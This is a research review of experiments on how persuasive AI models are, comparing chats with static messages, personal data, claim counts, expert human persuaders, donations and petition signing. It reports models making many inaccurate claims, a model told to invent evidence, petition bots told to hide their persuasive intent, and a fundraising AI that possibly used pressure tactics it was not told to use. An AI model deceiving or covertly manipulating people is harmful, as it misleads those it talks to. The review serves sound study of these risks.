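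The researchers conclude that people with few computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way, but only the persuading model can run on a laptop. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and it had to score twelve replies at every turn. With this reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o alone. The experiment doesn't show how well the smaller model would do with a reward model of its own size.

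For models that developers had already post-trained, the reward model added only 0.63 pp (0.21 to 1.05). The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the best of twelve is not much better than the rest. They also think their design understates what the method can do, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same assigned strategy. A reward model that could choose between strategies would have more varied replies to pick from.

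The reward model's success might be evidence that adaptation helps, since the model takes the conversation into account. But it might equally have picked replies that would have persuaded anyone. Testing a reward model that scores each candidate reply without the preceding conversation could separate these explanations.

### Personal data and flexible tactics

The experiments also tested particular kinds of adaptation, which produced small gains. The system could use personal data for about half the participants. After the first experiment, the data also included details such as age, party and trust in AI. The researchers supplied the data in three ways: in the model's instructions, in its training examples, and to the reward model that chose among replies.

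On average, personal data added 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, and no method in any experiment added more than 1 pp. The gain didn't clearly rise with model capability. It was close to zero for both groups of models in the first round of conversations. In the third experiment, it was 0.77 pp for commercial models without a reward model.

Responding to people could still be useful despite the small gain from the data, because the first two or three turns will often reveal a person's main objection to a model without it. A model with access to private messages or months of past conversations might also gain more than one given only a person's age and party.

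The eight prompts provide another test. One of them, called "mega", described several strategies and told the model to switch between them according to what was working. It comes closest to asking for real-time changes in tactics, and it beat the plain instruction to be persuasive by 1.37 pp (0.92 to 1.81). But a prompt that told the model to stick to facts and evidence throughout beat the plain instruction by more, 2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75).

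The strategies that depend most on listening did worst. Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out the person's views before arguing, was 1.53 pp less effective than the plain instruction. Moral reframing, which ties the proposal to the person's own values, was 0.78 pp less effective. With the commercial models in the third experiment, deep canvassing was 3.47 pp less effective than the plain instruction.

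These figures are evidence against the view that AI persuades mainly by reading people and adjusting to them, at least for models of early 2025 arguing about politics for nine minutes. The researchers caution that such strategies may work better when humans use them, perhaps because people see an AI as less empathetic. Deep canvassing also uses up turns on questions, which leaves fewer for arguments in a conversation of at most ten turns. A scammer who has a week to talk to someone would have more time for questions.

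### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive conversations all contained many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 pp (0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that claim density explains 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among the models that developers had post-trained.

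Claim density accounts for much of the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer one made about eight more claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, that comes to 2.3 pp, or roughly three-quarters of the gap. Claim density accounts for much less of the reward model's success. The Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation when they used it, which would account for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. Better-chosen replies are a plausible explanation for the rest.

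Making more claims doesn't always make a model more persuasive, however. When told to use facts, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and had an effect of 11.8 pp, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and had an effect of 15.5 pp.

Claim density may also explain how the conversation advantage could grow with capability. The instruction to use facts raised the August 2024 GPT-4o's effect by 1.8 pp and GPT-4.5's by 5.0 pp, and a conversation has room for the extra claims that a 200-word message lacks. If this is the main mechanism, a stronger model's advantage comes less from tailoring than from having an answer to each new point the person raises. The researchers didn't give the instruction to models writing static messages, so those might have improved too.

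The claims became less reliable as they multiplied. Across all conversations, 81% were accurate, meaning that an AI fact-checker with web search scored them above 50 out of 100. Its scores also agreed well with those of the human fact-checkers. Under the instruction to use facts, accuracy fell for every model in the third experiment:

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, told to use facts |
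|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

Scale itself does not seem to be the cause. Among the uniformly trained models, accuracy rose with scale, by about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

To estimate the maximum combined effect of these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data. These conversations shifted people's views by 15.9 pp on average, compared with 9.4 pp across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, the effect was 26.1 pp (26.5 in the preprint). The models made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

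It is less clear that the false claims contributed to persuasion. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth, and compared it with the same model under the standard instruction to use facts. The deceptive version was no more persuasive (−0.73 percentage points, interval −1.74 to 0.28). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims quickly. But the instruction to deceive raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so both groups of participants read a similar mix of true and false claims. The test is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive a model that lied freely could be.

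## Studies where conversation or personal data added little

The conversation advantage of about 3 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured (41% to 52% by their own figures) comes from the largest experiments on the question. Several other studies found a smaller advantage or none. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two survey experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against the view each participant started with, in one of four ways:

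| Treatment | Format | Personal data | What GPT-4 had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | One message | No | Write the most persuasive message it could |
| Customised message | One message | Yes | Tailor the message to the reader |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn chat | Yes | Give the strongest arguments |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn chat | Yes | Draw out the person's own reasons to change, adding no new arguments |

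The control groups chatted or read about board games. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the effects would increase down the table, but the generic message, the customised message and direct persuasion had about the same effect. Most treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

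Because both chats used personal data, the fairest test of conversation compares direct persuasion with the customised message. To check whether the treatments made similar arguments, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence what each participant had been told, converted the summaries into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and plotted them. The summaries from different treatments overlapped, so the core arguments were similar. But a one-sentence summary looks the same whether a chat contained three supporting facts or twenty, so this check can't rule out a difference in claim density.

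The article plots each treatment's effect relative to the control group, without confidence intervals for the differences between treatments. Argyle and colleagues say they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 percentage points. If that means the usual 80% chance of detection, the 95% confidence interval around a difference extends about 1 percentage point either way.

These experiments would therefore probably have detected an advantage of 3 pp, but they might have missed a proportional one. GPT-4.5's conversations were about 50% more effective than its messages, and 50% of a 3 pp effect is 1.5 pp, right at the limit of what these experiments could detect. The two sets of results conflict only if conversation adds a fixed number of percentage points.

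The chats may also have been less persuasive than they could have been. They lasted a few minutes at most, and for direct persuasion GPT-4 was instructed to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) also found no difference, in a Hebrew-language experiment with 200 people. Participants changed 19.2% of their answers after a Telegram chat with GPT-4 and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the format doesn't matter, but each group had only 50 people answering five questions. Even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.8-point gap would extend about 7 points either way. The percentages also include changes away from the bot's position.

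### A single message tailored to the reader

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) compared conversation with a single message on conspiracy theories, where AI has much larger effects. In the experiment, 903 Americans described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-5.2 then argued with some of them over several turns and sent others a single tailored message. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

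Relative to the control group, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points. The message's effect was 79% as large as the dialogue's (95% interval 58% to 101%). More people dropped out of the dialogue, and counting dropouts' beliefs as unchanged reduces the gap from 2.8 points to 2.2.

The dialogue's lead of 2.8 percentage points is close to the 2.94 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. It looks small here because the message alone had such a large effect. But the message was already adapted to its reader, so the lead measures only what further replies added and excludes whatever both formats gained from addressing the person's own reasons.

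Dialogue did better in a comparison with untailored text. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers recruited 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Five turns with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who either had an unrelated chat or read a fact sheet about the attack. A fact sheet can't answer each reader's own theory, so the AI's success could come from tailoring, the back-and-forth, or more forceful arguments.

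### Why pooling the studies doesn't help yet

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It compared eight estimates from one-shot messages with four from interactive conversations, though its table of studies lists seven and five. One-shot messages did slightly worse, by 0.048 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant (interval −0.200 to 0.101, p = .525).

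If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, that interval runs from a 4 pp advantage for conversation to a 2 pp advantage for static messages. It includes both zero and the full advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Adding participants to the same seven studies would narrow it little, because about three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between studies. Narrowing it to 1 pp either way would take more studies, with about nine times as many estimates in total (roughly 108) if the new ones varied as much as the old.

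Even 108 estimates of this kind would not measure how much conversation adds to persuasion, because each one is the AI's lead over human persuaders in the same format. If conversation made both humans and AI 3 percentage points more persuasive, the AI's lead would be the same in both formats, and the meta-analysis would show no difference.

Hölbling and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for topic and for the language model used. The disadvantage of one-shot messages then grew to 0.494 standard deviations (0.220 to 0.768), which would be a very large effect. They warn that the statistical model may be overfitted, since it estimates six parameters from 12 data points. Format is also hard to separate from language model and topic. All the GPT-3 studies used one-shot messages and all the Claude studies used conversation. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its messages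 were about health while its conversations were about politics.

### GPT-4 with and without personal data

The best-known evidence that personal data makes an AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans each took a randomly assigned side on a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Half the opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage.

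The researchers measured the odds that a person would agree more with their opponent's side afterwards, relative to debates between humans without personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |

The 81% reflects both personalisation and the switch from a human opponent to GPT-4. People often misread it as the gain from personalisation alone, as Dalmiere and colleagues do. The gain from the data alone is the ratio of the first two rows, 1.812 / 1.219, or about 49%.

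The original article reported that gain as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected this calculation error in *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), and they now say that this comparison can't establish an advantage for personalisation. With 150 debates per condition, an estimate of 49% could easily come from a much smaller true effect.

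Other work suggests that the true effect of personalisation is small. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), GPT-4's personalised messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones, however many personal attributes it used. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts cautioned that this might be a lower bound, since stronger models could make better use of the data. When Hackenburg and colleagues later tested newer models in conversation, personal data increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points.

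*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones only in the second study. In both, messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones, so a persuader with inaccurate data could do better by sending generic messages.

### What could explain the different results

A difference in model strength is one possible explanation, since Argyle and colleagues and Havin and Kleinman used GPT-4, an older model than those Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Neither study varied the model, so neither can test this. But the advantage of conversation over a single message would have had to jump from about zero with GPT-4 to 3 pp with GPT-4o, its close successor. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4o, yet its advantage from conversation was no larger. This suggests that the advantage doesn't grow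 quickly with capability, but the evidence is weak because the topic differed and GPT-5.2's single message was already tailored.

Longer exposure could also matter, since the conversations of Hackenburg and colleagues lasted longer than those of Argyle and colleagues. Costello and colleagues tested the effect of text length in another experiment, with GPT-4. Telling the model to be brief cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 at full length. Halving the text did not visibly weaken the effect, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. The shorter version was still nearly three times as long as a 200-word message, so the first few hundred extra words may matter more than later ones.

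There is better evidence that new facts matter. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, it relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. The model was also less persuasive in the motivational interviews of Argyle and colleagues. In both cases it could respond to what people said but had little or no new evidence to offer. If conversation has an advantage because it supplies facts, that advantage should be small when the static message already contains the best ones. None of these experiments shows whether a conversation helps the model choose its facts.

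Testing that requires giving both formats the same facts. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the same five facts about recycling or public transport through an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game. Eleven of the 14 chatbot users said the topic had become more important to them, compared with four of the 14 essay readers. This suggests that conversation can help even when it adds no facts. But participants were judging their own change of mind, and they also enjoyed the chatbot more. In both groups, 29% said they were more willing to act.

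The topic may matter too. Many Americans have firm views on immigration and schools, which leaves less room for any format to do better than another. Argyle and colleagues covered only two issues, too few to test this. Hackenburg and colleagues' third experiment covered hundreds, so a reanalysis could show whether the advantage shrinks on the most familiar ones.

### Reading someone else's conversation

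The effect of adaptation would be easier to isolate if one person chatted with an AI about a proposal and a second person read the transcript. Both would see the same claims at the same length, but the AI would have chosen those claims in response to the first person only. If the reader's opinion changed just as much, the extra material would explain why conversation persuades more than a 200-word message. If it changed less, adaptation would be a likely reason.

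No published experiment appears to have tested an AI persuader by showing people a transcript of its conversation with someone else. Costello and colleagues came closest by testing a single message, but that message was still tailored to the reader and lacked the later replies that a transcript would include.

A weakness of this design is that the reader doesn't take part. Typing an objection and getting an answer may hold people's attention better than reading someone else's exchange, and a gap between the two groups would include that difference. A third group could chat with a system that sends them replies written for another person. But those replies would often fail to address what they wrote, and the donation appeals aimed at the wrong reader suggest that mismatched text can be worse than generic text. The comparison would then exaggerate the value of adaptation. Pairing people who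 raised the same main objection would make the replies fit better, but would leave some adaptation in the control group.

Sample size is less of an obstacle. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 3,100 people per group would be enough to measure the gap between participants and readers to within 1 percentage point, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than 42,000 people.

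## AI against debaters and professional canvassers

Another way to separate adaptation from volume is to limit how much the AI writes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in one of four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, including world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. They preregistered the design and main analyses of each experiment, released the results in June 2026 and revised them in November.

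None of the four experiments included a static message, so they can't measure the advantage of conversation over fixed text. They measure AI's lead over a person who can also adapt during the conversation, which makes them more useful for studying where an AI's strength in conversation comes from.

The first three experiments mostly followed the design of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Targets rated a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after a chat of up to ten turns. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Unlike in the 2025 experiments, a website randomly paired each of the other targets with either an AI persuader or a human persuader who was online at that moment, without telling them which. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. People could return for up to five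 conversations, each on a new issue, and the analysis accounted for repeat visits and for some persuaders being better than others.

The AI persuaders across the four experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the first three, the researchers told every model to persuade by supplying information, because that strategy had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The results therefore concern models that argue from factual claims, true or false, and provide little evidence about models told to use guilt or false urgency.

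### Four classes of human persuader

The researchers recruited 295 human persuaders. The random laypeople came from Prolific, an online panel of paid participants. The selected laypeople had won a separate four-round persuasion tournament that the researchers ran to find better amateurs. The elite debaters had competed at world-championship level. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

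The experts had a fair chance to prepare. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they went through hours of structured live practice. They also competed for bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
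| Selected laypeople | 7.3 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The effects in the table are relative to the non-political chat. The effects for selected laypeople and debaters are AI's overall effect of 12.9 pp minus its lead over each group.

AI's lead over the debaters is larger than the debaters' 3.6 pp lead over random members of the public. The canvassers did about as well as the amateurs who had won the tournament. This may reflect the task more than the canvassers' ability, since they raise money for charities and don't usually type arguments about topics such as the monarchy. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive by voice, by video or in person, where rapport could matter more. But they cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive listening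 didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the human groups. Uneven dropout can create a false difference, for instance if people annoyed by an argument left before giving their final rating. The researchers recalculated AI's lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero.

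### Coaching the debaters

The second experiment tested whether the debaters could learn to do what the AI did. Forty-three of them returned to use a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and read the instructions it had followed. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the target, and check what the AI would have written instead at any point.

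AI's lead over coached debaters was 4.1 pp. Its lead over uncoached debaters was 4.6 pp when the researchers pooled AI's results from the first three experiments, and 6.0 pp when they let AI's effect differ between experiments, so the lead was 0.5 to 1.9 pp smaller with coaching. This difference may overstate the effect of coaching, because the researchers did not assign debaters to it at random. The coached debaters were returning participants who had already had a full round of practice and may have been keener than the rest.

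The debaters had seen the AI's instructions and replies, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. But they couldn't write as much or as quickly as the AI. The unconstrained AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters in the first experiment had averaged 51 words in 92 seconds. At that pace, a debater would need almost nine minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's.

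### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The same experiment therefore included a constrained AI that had to match the debaters in how much it wrote. The software also delayed each of its replies by a random time centred on 92 seconds.

Controlling length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers let individual messages vary and corrected the average. Each day they gave the model a new target length:

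target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring its final average down to the debaters' 51 if it met that target. The constrained AI actually averaged about 55 words.

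These limits reduced AI's total effect by roughly a third and cut its lead over the coached debaters, the best-prepared humans, from 4.1 pp to 0.0.

Targets also rated their partners. When the AI was constrained, their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 percentage points, feeling understood fell by 6.8 points, and enjoyment fell by 6.4. They rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, but this evidently did not make up for its weaker arguments.

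The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions of the first two experiments, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90). However, each fit uses only a handful of averages, and with so few points a high R² can easily arise by chance.

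Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI kept its lead after they adjusted for the number of claims. The remaining difference between AI and humans was −0.9 pp (95% interval −3.0 to 1.1) without the constrained AI and 1.4 pp (−0.1 to 3.0) with it. Neither differs significantly from zero. But the first interval is compatible with an AI lead of up to about 1 pp that claims don't explain, and the second with one of up to about 3 pp, which would be a large part of a lead of 4 or 5 pp. The researchers say only that claims account for "much of" the advantage.

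Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but a persuader's accuracy had little bearing on how much it persuaded people within one conversation. As with the 2025 experiments, this doesn't establish that a model could lie freely without becoming less persuasive.

The returns to volume diminish quickly. If every conversation ran for the typical seven turns, the unconstrained AI wrote about 2,060 words and the constrained one about 385:

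| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | about 2,060 | about 385 | 81% |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | 68% |
| Persuasive effect | about 12.9 pp | about 8.8 pp | 32% |

The constrained AI made a claim every 32 words, compared with every 56 for the unconstrained one, so it apparently cut padding before facts. If making fewer claims caused the whole 4.1 pp drop, each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.5 pp. Going from 12 claims to 24 would then add as much as going from 37 to 74.

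### Is volume the source of the advantage?

The volume of the AI's output is the best available explanation for its lead over humans. When researchers experimentally changed that volume, the lead vanished, and ratings about information fell the most.

Adaptation may still matter in conversation, because the debaters were adapting too. They read each objection and answered it, as competitive debaters are trained to do. If answering objections adds 3 pp to both the AI's effect and the debater's, the difference between them stays the same. The tie suggests that, per word, the AI was about as good as a coached debater at choosing what to say and responding to the target. It does not show how much less persuasive either would have been if they had ignored the target.

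Cutting the AI's replies to 55 words may also have reduced its ability to adapt. A target who raises two doubts and mentions a relative on a state pension gives a persuader three things to respond to. A 294-word reply can address all three, but a 55-word reply can address perhaps one. Targets felt less understood, which fits this explanation, though perceived argument strength fell nearly twice as much.

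The design also changed length and delay together. Over seven turns, delays of 92 seconds add up to almost 11 minutes of waiting, and some targets may have lost interest or switched to another window. Two more groups, one receiving short replies immediately and the other long replies after a delay, would separate the effects of length and delay. A third group, reading a static text with as many words and claims as the unconstrained AI's replies, would show how much of the AI's effect could be due to adaptation.

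Finally, the researchers had told the models to persuade with information, so it isn't surprising that the amount of information separated strong persuaders from weak ones. An AI that persuaded by building trust or exploiting a fear might gain much less from giving more information and much more from understanding the target.

If volume does explain the lead, a newer model would need more or better facts to pull further ahead of humans, because GPT-4o was already fast enough to write 300 words in a few seconds. The diminishing returns limit how much the extra facts can add.

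### Did the newer models do better?

The six models include two pairs from successive generations, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Judging by the experiments' dates and the number of models in each, the first two experiments probably used Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the third probably used Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The issues, format and strategy stayed the same, so comparing the first experiment with the third should roughly compare model generations.

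Adding AI's lead to the effect of the humans it faced gives an estimate of AI's own effect. This is 4.7 + 8.2 = 12.9 pp for the first experiment, which used random laypeople, and 6.9 + 5.9 = 12.8 pp for the third, which used canvassers. By this estimate, the newer models appear to have made no progress.

However, this comparison is circular. The published leads come from an analysis that pools the first three experiments and estimates a single effect for AI. Adding AI's lead over any human class to that class's own effect gives this pooled effect, apart from rounding, so the two sums would agree even if the newer models had done much better or much worse.

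The 6.0 pp lead over the debaters is more informative. It comes from the analysis that let AI's effect differ between experiments, and it is 1.4 pp larger than the pooled lead. Unless the debaters' own score changed in the reanalysis, the AIs they faced did better than the average AI across the three experiments. Those AIs were probably the older models, and progress between generations would have made them do worse than average. Hackenburg and colleagues also report no meaningful differences between the three experiments when analyzed separately, which makes a large improvement from one generation to the next unlikely.

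These results could still hide a small improvement. The third experiment had different participants, recruited later, and if the inferred line-up is right, an xAI model replaced a Google one. A weak xAI model could cancel out a gain by the other two models. The researchers also chose their sample sizes to compare AI with humans, not one model with another, and aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human class.

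The estimates for individual models are in the paper's supplement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the models but gives no figures. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were the strongest, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes both Opus models, but the researchers also describe Opus 4.6 as the consistently best performer. In this ranking the developer seems to matter more than the release date, since Opus 4.1 beat the newer GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Post-training is a plausible reason, as it was for the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o in 2025.

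Results from other experiments don't show a clear rise either. In spring 2025, GPT-4.5, told to use facts, made 22 claims per conversation and moved people by 15.5 pp. With similar instructions, the models in the newer experiments made 37 claims per conversation, but their average effect was 12.9 pp. The later figure covers only ten issues, compared with hundreds for the earlier one, and some of the ten were familiar, such as immigration and assisted dying, so opinions may have been harder to move.

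Results over a longer period show some sign of progress. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 six-turn, Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, and 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21 on average score. A draw in that contest and a clear win in the later one would be consistent with better models. But five independent raters judged the quality of each debate, and nobody measured whether it changed the raters' minds. Llama might have won by more on the measure Hackenburg and colleagues used, or the newer models might have won by less on the raters' scores.

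### Asking for real money

A lead in changing attitudes may not carry over to actions, so the fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with the fundraising firm AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each target chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers recruited from the firm, or with an AI about something non-political. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The typical conversation took five turns and ten minutes.

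The researchers switched the AI's strategy to explaining concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in earlier research on getting people to act.

The AI raised more money than the canvassers. In the June version of the paper, the AI increased the average donation from a £1 bonus by 17.2 pence relative to the control group (95% interval 11.3 to 23.1), and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The AI's lead was 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1). The revised version reports a lead of 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, instead of nearly three times.

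The "three times" ratio is less certain than the AI's lead over the canvassers. The June interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from zero to about 13 pence, and dividing by a number that might be close to zero can give almost any multiple. The ratio therefore should not be applied to other campaigns.

In the June analysis, the share of people who donated was 6.0 pp higher after talking to the AI than after talking to the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pp higher.

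The targets answered 14 questions about seven possible reasons for giving, and rated the AI above the canvassers on every question. The largest differences were on forming a concrete plan to give (15.0 pp) and on being led from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 pp). Information about impact, the only strategy the AI had been told to use, came third (10.3 pp). The seven reasons also included appeals to emotion and the expectation of regret. The AI may have used forms of pressure that it had not been told to use. Or people who had enjoyed the conversation and donated may have rated the AI highly on everything, which would explain why it scored higher on all 14 questions. Counting the tactics in the AI's own messages, as Akbulut and colleagues did, would help to decide between these explanations.

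Linch argues that the paper overstates this result because the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound, and results at that scale may not generalise to ordinary donations. The firm's record supports the objection. Its donors gave about £36 each on average, from money they already regarded as theirs, while the targets in the experiment were giving away part of a bonus from a study they had just taken part in. The researchers call the behaviour low-stakes and say that results might differ for large or recurring donations or for votes. The experiment also had no constrained AI, so it doesn't show whether volume matters as much for raising money as for changing opinions.

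A lead in a paid study also doesn't guarantee influence elsewhere, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Hackenburg and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that it is hard to get people to give a stranger's arguments fourteen minutes of sustained attention without paying them, and that a message's reach often matters more than its persuasiveness.

### Five to ten months later

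The researchers measured the targets' attitudes again five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after one month. The models and issues differ, but together the results suggest that the effect keeps fading after the first month.

If the effects of the human persuaders faded at the same rate, AI's lead over the elite debaters would have shrunk from 4.6 pp to about 0.7 pp. A lead that small could still matter in a close referendum if the conversations took place months before the vote and reached much of the electorate. AI's lead would matter much more in the last few days of a campaign, or in a fraud that needs only one transfer of money, because the effect would need to last only hours.

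## Votes, petitions and donations

Most results so far are changes in how strongly people agree with a claim. People who pay for persuasion usually want a vote, a signature or a payment, and someone can agree with a cause for years without acting on it. When Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI and professional canvassers ask for real money, the AI's lead in changing opinions carried over to donations. But that test used one model with one strategy, so it doesn't show whether the methods that change opinions most also produce the most action.

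### Real names on real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with two experiments in the United Kingdom. The first collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 and the second collected 9,950 in March 2026, from 14,779 people in all. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on causes such as proportional representation, the treatment of mother pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work.

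Most participants then chatted with a frontier model for an average of five turns and seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group, about a fifth of participants, chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign, which meant going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicking to sign. The researchers counted only completed signatures.

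The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also donated 8 pence more to the organisation from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second, the share who directed a 25 pence donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 percentage points. The researchers reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the conversations' effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though results varied widely between studies.

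It is less clear how much of this effect came from skilled persuasion. The control group discussed an unrelated topic, so the effect includes any signatures that a clear explanation of the petition and a request to sign it would have produced on their own. A static message might have achieved much of the same effect, but neither experiment included one, so the advantage of conversation over a static message in getting people to act remains unknown.

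The larger effect in the second experiment is also poor evidence that newer models are better at this. Both experiments included one prompt that told the model to give information about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 pp to 16.2 pp. For the second experiment, the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they also replaced two of the eight petitions and recruited a new sample.

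### Opinions and signatures moved separately

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much each conversation changed people's support for the petition, and checked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the second had eight, one for each strategy. The correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

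There are too few conditions to show that the true correlation is zero. By the standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 with 15 conditions and from −0.60 to 0.79 with eight. The first interval rules out a strong correlation but not a moderate one, and the second rules out very little. Chance variation in the signing rates also pulls the correlation towards zero by hiding part of any real pattern. In the first experiment, which had roughly 430 people in each condition, that variation is several percentage points either way.

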